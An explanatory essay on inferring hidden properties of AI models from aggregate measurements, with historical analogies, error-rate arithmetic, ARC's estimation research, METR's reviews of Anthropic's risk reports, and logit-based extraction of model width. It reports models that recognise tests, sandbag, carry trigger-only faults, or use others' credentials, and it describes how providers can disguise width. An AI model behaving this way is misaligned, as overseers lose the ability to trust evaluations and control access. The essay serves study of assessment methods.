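# Certifying hidden properties of trained AI models from aggregate measurements

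## Measuring what cannot be tested directly

Some facts about a trained AI model cannot be tested directly. A company may withhold the model's size or the list of texts it learned from, and a fault may appear only on rare inputs. An outside assessor can still measure the model as a whole, for instance by counting its correct answers to thousands of questions, and infer the hidden fact from the total. A *certificate* is the resulting claim, together with its error rates and the class of models for which they hold. This kind of inference is much older than computers, and its most familiar example is the story of Archimedes and the crown.

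### The crown of Syracuse

The Roman architect Vitruvius, in *On Architecture*, tells how Hiero, king of Syracuse in the third century BC, gave a contractor a weighed amount of gold to make a crown. The finished crown had the right weight, but someone accused the contractor of keeping some of the gold and replacing it with silver. Hiero asked the mathematician Archimedes to find out. The crown was an offering to the gods, so Archimedes could not cut or melt it. He made two lumps, one of gold and one of silver, each as heavy as the crown, and lowered them in turn into a vessel full to the brim. The silver spilled more water than the gold. The crown also spilled more than the gold, which showed that the contractor had mixed in silver.

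Modern densities turn the story into a calculation. Gold weighs 19.32 grams per cubic centimetre and silver 10.49, so a kilogram of gold fills 51.8 cm³ and a kilogram of silver 95.3 cm³. Suppose that the crown weighs one kilogram and fills 64.8 cm³, and write *s* for the share of silver by mass. If the crown contains only these two metals, and if their volumes simply add, then

volume = 51.8 × (1 − *s*) + 95.3 × *s* = 51.8 + 43.5 × *s*

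and therefore *s* = (64.8 − 51.8) / 43.5, or about 0.30. The contractor kept 300 grams of gold.

The share of silver is the *hidden property*, which the assessor cannot test directly. The volume is the *aggregate signal*, a measurement of the whole that does not show the parts separately. The equation is the *linking law*, the assumed relation between share and volume, which Archimedes has to invert to estimate the share from the volume. The two lumps are the *calibration set*, samples of known composition that he uses to determine the numbers 51.8 and 95.3 in the law.

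Historians put little trust in the story. Armand D'Angour, an Oxford classicist, writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *Eureka* that its only ancient source is Vitruvius, who wrote about two centuries after Archimedes died. D'Angour doubts that a craftsman would have dared to rob a tyrant, and suspects that the tale grew out of a giant ship Archimedes built for Hiero, since the Greek word *koronê* could mean either a crown or a keel. The difference in water level would also have been hard to measure. According to figures from NYU's website *The Golden Crown*, a crown with 30% silver would displace 13 cm³ more water than an equal weight of pure gold. In a vessel 20 centimetres across at the mouth, wide enough for a large wreath, that raises the water by only 0.41 millimetres more, a difference that surface tension, clinging drops and trapped air could easily hide.

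The overflow vessel and the balance both rely on the difference in volume between the crown and an equal weight of gold, but only the balance makes that difference large enough to read. If the crown hangs from one arm and a kilogram of gold from the other, and both are lowered into water, the crown loses 64.8 grams of apparent weight and the gold loses 51.8. The beam tips by 13 grams, which ancient scales could detect. Galileo proposed an instrument of this sort in 1586, in a short treatise that NYU reproduces in translation. He marked the beam where the counterweight balanced pure gold under water, marked it again for pure silver, and wound fine wire between the marks to make a scale. In the treatise's example, 40 turns on one side of the counterweight and 21 on the other mean 40 parts of gold to 21 of silver.

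### How the crown could mislead

The calculation depends on two assumptions that even careful weighing cannot check. One is that the crown contains only gold and silver. Copper has a density of 8.96 g/cm³, so a kilogram of it fills 111.6 cm³, and a gold crown with about 22% copper has the same volume as one with 30% silver. A crown with 15% silver and 11% copper also has that volume. Copper is a *confound*, meaning something other than the hidden property that also changes the aggregate signal. A sealed air bubble is another confound, and each cubic centimetre of air adds 2.3 percentage points to the apparent share of silver.

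The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's reading from a measurement outcome. The reading is a state of the instrument, such as the water level. The outcome is a claim about the object, and it depends on a model of everything that could have affected the reading. "The crown displaces 64.8 cm³" is close to a reading. "The crown is 30% silver" is an outcome, and someone who suspects copper instead of silver will infer a different composition from the same displacement. The more modest claim that the crown is not solid pure gold holds even if the other metal is copper, and the word "solid" keeps it true if the crown is pure gold with a bubble inside.

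Tungsten causes the opposite problem. Its density is 19.25 g/cm³, almost that of gold, so a crown with 30% tungsten has the same volume as a pure one to the first decimal place, 51.8 cm³. From that crown's volume, the linking law gives an estimate of about 0.1% silver. Ancient goldsmiths had no tungsten, but a modern forger does, so a volume of 51.8 cm³ is now very little evidence that a crown is pure. A bigger vessel or a finer scale would hardly help. An assessor therefore has to consider *identifiability*, whether a reading can settle the question at all, before worrying about precision.

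The other assumption is that volumes add, which is nearly true of gold and silver. But mixing 50 cm³ of ethanol with 50 cm³ of water makes only 96 to 97 cm³, because the two kinds of molecule pack together more tightly than either does alone. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the signal from two parts together is not the sum of their separate signals. Calibrating on pure samples can't reveal an interaction, because it appears only in mixtures. If an alloy of 30% silver shrank by 1% on mixing, Archimedes would have estimated the silver at 28.5%.

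### What a trained model is

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a long calculation with a fixed series of steps. It takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. It combines them, mostly by multiplying and adding, with stored numbers called *weights* or *parameters*. Large models have many billions of weights. The result is a probability for every token that could come next.

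Developers start with random weights, run the model over its *training data*, a collection of text that can reach trillions of tokens, and score its predictions with a measure called the *loss*. The loss for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is 0.69 if the probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. A program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats the process on the next batch of text. Further training, with other scores, shapes how the model responds to requests.

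Anyone who has the finished file can count the weights and read each one exactly, but the weights are not labeled with what they mean. A piece of knowledge usually depends on a great many weights, each of which also contributes to many other things. Quite different files can also hold what is in effect the same model. The model calculates its output through layers of units, and swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the file but leaves every output the same. The number of ways to order a layer of 1,000 units has more than 2,500 digits. Researchers in *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside such networks, have traced some particular mechanisms, but they have no general way to tell from a file of weights what texts went into it or whether it has a hidden fault.

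An assessor also cannot try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs that are exactly ten tokens long. For many commercial models, the assessor can see only the model's answers and does not have the model file.

The remaining evidence comes from aggregate signals, such as average loss over a body of text or accuracy on a long list of questions. Average loss hides variation between documents. An average of 2.0 may mean 2.0 on every document, or 1.0 on half of them and 3.0 on the rest. Confounds are also easy to find. A high accuracy score may come from a large model, or from a smaller one whose training data included the answers.

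### The problem of nomic measurement

Archimedes had access to pure gold and pure silver, and nobody needed a theory of density to recognise them. Many quantities have no such reference. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, calls this difficulty "the problem of nomic measurement" in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004), where nomic means "having to do with laws". NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives the argument in four steps. A scientist wants to measure a quantity X. X is not observable, so the scientist infers it from an observable quantity Y. The inference needs a law that expresses X as a function of Y. But no experiment can establish the law, because the experiment would need values of X as well as Y, and the scientist cannot yet measure X.

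An even scale on a mercury thermometer assumes that mercury expands evenly as temperature rises. Checking this directly means plotting mercury's volume against the true temperature, which requires a thermometer one already trusts. A good theory of heat might predict the expansion instead, but physicists needed trustworthy thermometers to arrive at such a theory, as Chang explains in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. Thermometers filled with different liquids also gave different readings. With all of them set to 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26 when a mercury thermometer read 50.

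In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the most accurate thermometer fluid by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should end up halfway between the two temperatures. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, halfway was 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But his method assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the true temperatures of the mixtures were higher than De Luc's figures, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were lower. Deciding between them would have required knowing the true temperatures.

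Henri Victor Regnault made progress in the 1840s by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, whatever the true temperature might be. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, one mercury thermometer read 354.0 °C and another, made from a different glass, read 360.5 °C. Air thermometers passed. Two of them, filled to quite different densities, stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. The test's strength is that it needs hardly any theory. It can expose a bad instrument, but it cannot show that a consistent one is right, because an error common to all air thermometers would go unnoticed. According to NYU's notes, several types might also have passed while disagreeing with each other, or none might have passed.

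Chang's general answer is *epistemic iteration*, in which people start with a standard they know is poor, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. People began with the feeling of hot and cold. They noticed that liquid in a glass tube rose when things felt warmer, and trusted the tube for that reason. Later they came to trust the tube over the feeling. If someone moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bucket, the bucket feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but the liquid in the tube settles at a single level. Numbers were added later, and comparisons like Regnault's followed. Chang told The HPS Podcast that the process can also reach a dead end, as alchemy did, and then researchers have to start again from somewhere else.

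Philosophers disagree about what counts as success at this. Chang avoids describing it as getting closer to the truth, since nobody can compare a thermometer with temperature itself. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, replies that unrelated methods sometimes converge on one number, and that whether they do depends partly on what the world is like. Isaac's main example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin obtained it from the jiggling of grains in a liquid, and Robert Millikan from the electric charge on oil drops. Millikan treated the jiggling only as a source of noise.

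An assessor of AI models can use Isaac's argument without settling the philosophical question, provided the methods are unrelated. The essay *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* cautions that two instruments may agree because they track different properties that happen to occur together in the cases examined so far. This seems to be a real risk with AI models. Larger models have generally also had more training data, so a test of size and a test of data could agree on every ordinary model but disagree on an unusual one.

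### Whether there is something to measure

The thermometer succeeded partly because temperature is a real property. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), uses this point to criticize a common proposal for automating interpretability. In that proposal, people examine parts of a network and describe what each part seems to do, and developers then train a second network to produce similar descriptions. Wentworth compares this to having many people stick their fingers into things and report how hot those things feel, then training a network to imitate the reports, which would produce a poor thermometer.

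A real thermometer gives a single number that means the same to everybody and can be used to predict that, when two objects touch, the one with the higher reading will cool and the other will warm. According to Wentworth, most of the value lies in discovering that regularity, and the device comes after. The crown fits this account well, since Archimedes' method works because a metal's density stays the same whatever shape a goldsmith gives it.

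A commenter objected that weight and temperature are properties of a physical system at a given moment, under laws that people understand, and that alignment may not be that kind of property. Measuring it would apparently require saying what it is a function of, and the answer might be all of human values. Wentworth replied that the argument was not specifically about measuring alignment, and that researchers have to discover which quantities are natural to measure rather than choose them. The commenter accepted this but warned that if people measure something that is not a natural quantity and then optimise for the score, they are likely to get systems that do well on the score and badly on whatever it was meant to represent.

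This exchange leaves open how many properties of AI models are like temperature. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explicitly assumes that AI systems have stable underlying attributes that measurements can represent. General capability may not be such an attribute. As *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* notes, if one model is better at writing Python and another at translating Latin, their ranking depends on which tasks the assessor cares about.

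Narrower properties are better defined. A model has a definite number of weights, and a given book either was or was not in its training data, whether or not anyone outside the company can find out. To measure size, an assessor can also use models whose developers have published their parameter counts as references, as Archimedes used lumps of known metal. No such references exist for the complexity of what a large model has learned, so an assessor measuring that is in a position closer to De Luc's.

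## Stating the claim and its error rates

An assessor can choose among several claims about a property, even one with a definite value, such as a model's size. The same measurement may support both "the model has 70 billion weights" and "the model has at least 40 billion weights", and the looser claim is easier to defend. The chosen claim should be exact enough that anyone who later learned the truth could say whether it was right. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify, and that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

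### The parts of a certificate

Suppose that a company wants to use a model for programming and worries that it sometimes puts security holes into otherwise good code. Nobody can test the claim "this model is safe". A usable certificate might read:

> On ordinary programming requests, this model puts an exploitable security hole into fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers. The test behind this claim clears 10% of models that exceed that rate and flags 5% of models that do not. These figures hold for language models of up to 70 billion weights whose developers did not train them to evade the test.

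The property here is inserting security holes on ordinary requests. A model that inserts them only when a request contains a secret phrase could satisfy the certificate and still be dangerous. The threshold is 1 in 1,000. "Faulty" needs a threshold to have a clear meaning, since almost any model will occasionally write insecure code.

The *false positive rate* is the share of sound models that the test flags, here 5%. The *false negative rate* is the share of faulty models that it clears, here 10%. Both rates are percentages of models, whereas the threshold applies to the answers of a single model. The false negative rate also depends on how bad the faulty models are. A model that spoils 2 in 1,000 answers is harder to catch than one that spoils half, so the assessor should state what mix of faulty models the 10% is based on.

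The last sentence of the certificate gives the class of models, because a test's error rates apply to a particular class. Archimedes' equation is similarly limited to crowns made of gold and silver.

A different threshold can change the verdict on the same models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the risk that models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, would dangerously speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is only useful if it comes while the risk is still low.

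If the property is a quantity, the assessor also has to choose the form of the claim. A point estimate, such as 70 billion weights, will nearly always be a little off, so it needs to be reported with a typical error. An interval, such as 40 to 120 billion, needs a coverage rate, which is the share of models in the class for which intervals made this way contain the true size. A one-sided bound, such as "at least 40 billion", suits a regulation that applies only above a certain size. A lower bound taken from an interval is also wrong less often than the interval itself. If the interval misses the true size for 10% of models, equally often on each side, its lower end is wrong as a bound for only 5%.

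### Ranking, screening and certifying

An assessor who only wants to know which of two models is worse needs much weaker evidence. The score just has to rise and fall with the property, so a test that doubled every model's apparent rate of misbehaviour would still rank the models correctly.

OpenAI researchers found a milder version of this when they compared test results with real use. Some models are prone to metagaming, which means reasoning about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so the tests had made them look worse than they were. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores still tended to do better in production. The scores therefore helped to compare models, but nobody could have used them to tell how often a given model would ignore a warning in production.

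Screening means selecting, from many models, the ones that deserve a closer look. It can tolerate many false alarms if someone has time to follow them up, but the assessor needs at least rough values for both error rates to know how much work to expect and how many faulty models it will miss.

Certifying a single model is harder because no closer examination follows. The assessor needs a threshold fixed in advance, error rates measured on models of the same kind, and some idea of how common the fault is, unless someone has observed the fault directly. OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for misbehaviour, and these agents have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task. One confirmed case shows that a model can do this. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because its value depends on how often such searches find a fault that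 is present.

### Why most alarms can be false

If a detector catches 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and it screens 10,000 models of which 1% are faulty, it flags 90 of the 100 faulty models and misses 10. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound models and clears the other 9,405. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models are faulty, or about 15%. Of the 9,415 models it clears, 10 are faulty, or about 0.1%.

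The same calculation is quicker with odds. An alarm is 18 times as likely from a faulty model as from a sound one (0.90 / 0.05), so it multiplies the odds of a fault by 18, from 1 to 99 to 18 to 99. A clean result divides the odds by 9.5 (0.95 / 0.10). These two factors stay the same wherever the detector is used, but the final probability also depends on the *base rate*, the share of models that are faulty.

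| Base rate of faulty models | Share of alarms that are right | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

For most hidden faults, nobody knows the base rate. An assessor can publish the two error rates and let readers supply their own base rate, or give the answer for a range of base rates, as the table does. A clean result can also sound more impressive than it is. At a base rate of 1%, a model that passes is 99.9% likely to be sound, but it was already 99% likely to be sound before the test.

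The error rates may not carry over to the model under test. The 5% applies to a sound model only if it is *exchangeable* with the sound models used to estimate that rate, meaning that nobody could tell it apart from them better than chance. The 90% is often measured on *planted faults*, which researchers deliberately train into models, and accidental faults may be easier or harder to detect.

### What an AUROC leaves out

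Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random faulty model higher than a random sound one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or a base rate, so it is convenient for comparing detectors. But it does not determine either error rate, and two detectors with the same AUROC can be useful for opposite purposes.

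A hypothetical detector A scores 90% of faulty models above every sound model, and its scores for the other 10% have the same distribution as its scores for sound models. A random faulty model outscores a random sound one every time if it is in the first group and half the time if it is in the second, so the AUROC is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. Detector B scores 90% of sound models below every faulty model, and its scores for the other 10% have the same distribution as its scores for faulty models. Its AUROC is also 0.95.

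Among the 10,000 models with 100 faulty ones, A flags 90 faulty models and no sound ones when its threshold is just above the highest sound score, so all its alarms are right. B flags all 100 faulty models and 990 sound ones when its threshold is just below the lowest faulty score, so 9% of its alarms are right. Raising B's threshold would not increase that share, because above that point faulty and sound models have the same spread of scores. However, a clean result from B rules out a fault, while 10 of the 9,910 models that A clears are faulty.

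An assessor acting on an alarm should ask what share of faulty models the detector catches at a stated, low false positive rate, and one relying on a clean result, what share it misses.

### The limit of direct sampling

The simplest way to check a model for a rare fault is to try many inputs and count the failures. Suppose that the model fails on a share *p* of inputs, and that the assessor tries *n* of them, each drawn independently. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

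(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. A thousand trials without a failure put the bound at 0.3%, and a million put it at 3 in a million. That may still be too high, because a service that answers 100 million requests a day could fail 300 times a day at that rate. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the assessor would need three billion trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the bound by more than half, to about 4.7/*n*.

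Wu (2025) writes in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* that testing a model on *n* random inputs reveals almost nothing about behaviour much rarer than 1/*n*. For instance, a fault with a rate of 1 in 10 million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million trials.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand prompts made by changing the names in 100 templates may provide little more information than 100 independent trials, which would put the bound near 3% instead of 0.03%. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. If a model does behave differently in tests, a million trials without a failure would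 bound its failure rate only in tests, not in deployment.

The same arithmetic applies to a detector's own error rates. If researchers test a detector on 20 sound models and see no false alarms, its false positive rate could still be as high as 13.9% by the exact formula. At that rate, if 1% of models were unsound and the detector caught 90% of them, only 6% of its alarms would be right. To bring the upper bound on the false positive rate below 1%, researchers would need to test about 300 sound models with no false alarms, and large models are expensive to train.

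### Estimating rare failures from a network's internals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley research group led by Paul Christiano, is trying to get past this limit by calculating failure rates from a network's weights. The introduction to Christiano's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) describes the work as a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely.

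ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with a program that labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this rate, but an assessor who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, using about three million runs in total. This shortcut depends entirely on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

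ARC's target for the general case is the *matching sampling principle*. A sampler that runs a network *N* times and averages the outputs has an expected squared error of Var/*N*, where Var is the variance of the output from one input to the next. The principle holds that for every network design there is an estimator which does at least as well in about the same computing time, provided it receives a suitable explanation of the network's structure. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, and no human needs to be able to read it. Since an explanation could cheat by simply containing the answer, ARC asks the estimator to handle a whole family of questions, indexed by a context *c*, and requires that

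average over *c* of (estimate − true mean)² ≤ (average over *c* of Var) / *N*

The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose that a network takes *n*-bit inputs, that a crude argument puts its average output at 0, and that it outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tried. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would give 100/2ⁿ, counting only the inputs tried. This seems unreasonable for an ordinary network, but it makes sense for one that might behave well only on the inputs people check.

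ARC has succeeded mostly with networks whose weights are random. In 2025 its researchers found a mechanistic method that matches sampling at estimating the share of directions that lie on the right side of several random planes at once. They then turned to multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of network, with random weights. Their method, *cumulant propagation*, starts from the known distribution of the inputs. It calculates the means, variances and higher-order correlations of the first layer's units, uses those to calculate the next layer's, and continues to the output. One ARC researcher, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, calls the algorithm one of the programme's crown jewels. Averaged over random weights, it reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling.

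Training gives weights a structure that random weights lack, so error rates averaged over random weights don't apply to a commercial language model. ARC has made much less progress on trained networks than on random ones. It reported substantial progress, but not a solution, on a two-layer network with a very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer is trained. The ARC researcher also says that the group does not fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into a useful explanation, and that it has spent little time on realistic inputs such as the questions people put to a chatbot. Nobody has yet found a precise mathematical statement of *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which aims to notice when a model gets a good score for the wrong reasons.

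Under the plan, ARC would also record structure in the network as training creates it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that the finished code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If something similar happened to a network's weights, analysis of the finished file could fail. An outside assessor who receives only that file would not have the record from training.

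Wu tested simpler methods of this family on small language models, estimating the probability of particular outputs too rare for ordinary sampling to detect. Estimates from the models' internal activity clearly beat ordinary sampling, and *importance sampling* did better still. Importance sampling draws more of the inputs likely to produce the output, then corrects for having favoured them. Suppose a certain word appears in 1 of 100,000 inputs, and the model fails on 20% of the inputs that contain it. Those inputs add 2 in a million to the overall failure rate. A few hundred well-chosen trials can estimate that contribution, but finding the word is difficult. Wu also cautions that estimates from internals often come without provable bounds on their error. Such a method can give a point estimate for a certificate, but may not give a one-sided bound as 3/*n* does.

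### A current case: METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Published assessments of the strongest models rely on both evidence and judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes eight claims about misalignment. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" based on its earlier models and, separately, on its alignment assessment, and "somewhat unlikely" based on its experience with deliberately adversarial training and, separately, on how it trained the models in question. Adding up weak evidence is legitimate if the lines of evidence tend to fail independently, as ARC's example also required. But a model's ability to recognise tests could undermine more than one of them at once.

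On October 20, METR published its review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review,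 but made no redactions.

Doubt about whether a method would detect a higher risk is doubt about its false negative rate. In a hypothetical example, an assessor starts with a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the method returns "low" in 95% of cases where the risk is low. If the method also returns "low" in 80% of cases where the risk is high, a "low" result reduces the assessor's estimate only from 10% to 8.6%. If it returns "low" in 10% of those high-risk cases, the estimate falls to 1.2%. METR (2026) had raised this issue before, in its review of Anthropic's February report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, given that the model might know when it was being tested.

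Evidence of limited capability can also support a claim of low risk, even if alignment remains uncertain, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan poses little risk whatever its aims. Capability tests have their own false negatives, since a model might *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse on a test than it could. Anthropic judges that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but acknowledges that they might have more than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A certificate that depends on limited capability would need renewing for each stronger model.

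## Checking whether the reading can determine the property

No measurement of volume, however precise, could have told Archimedes whether the crown contained silver or copper. Statisticians call a property *identifiable* if possible systems that differ in it never give the same distribution of readings. In symbols, let *q*(θ) be the property of a system θ, and let P(θ) be the distribution of readings from that system. The property is identifiable if, for every pair of possible systems,

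*q*(θ) ≠ *q*(θ′) implies P(θ) ≠ P(θ′)

When the systems differ only in the property, a reading identifies the property if each value of it gives a different distribution of readings. Whether this holds depends on which systems count as possible, so a reading may identify a property among ordinary models but not in a wider class.

### More data and different data

Suppose that a model takes a test with four options per question, and the assessor wants to know *k*, the share of answers that the model really knows. On the other questions it guesses, and it is right with probability *g*. Its expected accuracy is

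*k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*

On four-option questions, a model that can answer 60% and picks at random on the rest scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 70%. A model that can answer only 40%, but can always rule out two wrong options on the rest, scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 70%. With a million questions, the assessor could measure the accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points and still could not tell which of the two models it was. Every possible score is equally likely from either model, so no score changes the odds between them.

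The assessor can solve this by narrowing the possibilities. If the assessor has good reason to think that the model guesses blindly, then *g* is 0.25 and *k* must be 60%. The assessor can also take a different kind of reading, by asking each question twice, with the options in a new order, and keeping both results. If the guesses are independent, the model that knows 60% of the answers will be right exactly once on 15% of the questions, and the model that knows 40% will be right exactly once on 30%.

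He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how many trials such a reading needs. They compare the true system with a rival that would make the claim false. Let P be the probability of an outcome under the true system and P′ its probability under the rival. The information distance *D* is the average of ln(P/P′) over the true system's outcomes. If some rival has a *D* of zero, a procedure with error rate α can assert the claim with probability at most α, however long it runs. If even the closest rival has a positive *D*, a procedure that is sure to reach the claim needs at least ln(1/α)/*D* trials on average. In the quiz, single answers give a *D* of zero. Pairs of answers give 0.067 if the model knows 60%, so an error rate of 5% requires an average of at least 3.0/0.067, or about 45 questions.

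### Reading a model's width from its scores

One hidden property of language models is almost perfectly identifiable. Just before a model produces its probabilities, it condenses the text so far into a list of *d* numbers, the *hidden vector*. The number *d* is the model's *width*, often a few thousand. The model then multiplies the hidden vector by a fixed grid of weights, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or *logit*. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, so the list of scores is much longer than the hidden vector used to calculate it.

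A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens shows why this gives the width away. Let its hidden vector be (*a*, *b*), and let W turn this into the scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Three prompts that lead to the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (1, −3) give these scores:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | −2 |
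| D | −1 | 2 | 4 |

An assessor who sees only the table can work out that the third column equals the second minus twice the first. The third prompt therefore adds no independent column, and the table's *rank*, the number of independent columns, is 2. More prompts would not raise the rank, because every new column would also be a combination of the first two.

In the general case, let Q be the matrix whose columns are the score vectors from *n* prompts, and let H be the matrix whose columns are the corresponding hidden vectors. Then Q = WH. Since W has only *d* columns, the rank of Q is at most *d*, and it equals *d* if W and H both have rank *d*.

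Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact combination of the others. The assessor therefore calculates the *singular values* of Q, which measure how far its columns spread along each of several perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. The table's singular values are 6.71, 5.48 and 0. If a rounding error changes the final 4 to 4.01, the third becomes about 0.002, still more than 2,000 times smaller than the second. The assessor estimates the width by counting the singular values before the sharpest drop.

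Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tried this on six models whose widths were public.

| Model | True width | Recovered width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

With OpenAI's permission, they then measured the widths of five of its commercial models, and the company confirmed all five. They published the widths of ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048) but agreed to withhold those of the GPT-3.5 Turbo models.

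Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same method in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). On small Pythia models, the singular values dropped at exactly the known width. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, they dropped between 4,600 and 4,650. Since developers usually choose powers of two, the researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096 and that faulty outputs had inflated the reading. About 500 corrupted score vectors, each adding a dimension, could have caused the difference.

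### What the width reading requires

The last step has to be linear, and the width has to be smaller than the vocabulary. Most language models meet both conditions. The hidden vectors must also use all *d* directions. GPT-2 Small fails this condition at the usual numerical precision because about a dozen of its directions are too faint to detect, although Carlini and colleagues could see them at a higher precision.

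A sharp drop can occur even when the hidden vectors don't use every direction. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy model with a width of 64 whose earlier layers confined the hidden vectors to 40 directions. The singular values dropped cleanly at 40 and showed no sign of the other 24 directions. With accurate scores, the rank is therefore a safe lower bound on the width. Corrupted scores raise the reading, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's 4,600 to 4,650 was better evidence for an upper bound. Ordinary random noise does less harm. Khilar added noise as large as the scores to another 64-wide toy model, and the largest drop still came after the 64th singular value, though it shrank from a factor of about 25,000 at the lowest noise level to 2.6.

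A provider can also falsify the reading. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to be 1,024 wide by adding random directions to its last step, faint enough to leave its predictions nearly unchanged. A certificate of width would therefore have to exclude models whose providers disguise their width.

Even a correct width does not determine the total number of weights. Finlayson and colleagues noted that most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion weights, but that a model that uses only some of its weights for each token could have many more. Other properties of the network do not affect the scores at all. Rotating every hidden vector, and rotating W to compensate, leaves every score the same. So does adding two units with equal inputs and opposite outputs to an earlier layer, because their effects cancel. Khilar used such a pair to widen a layer from 32 units to 34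 without affecting the model's outputs, so no number of scores could show which of the two networks had produced them.

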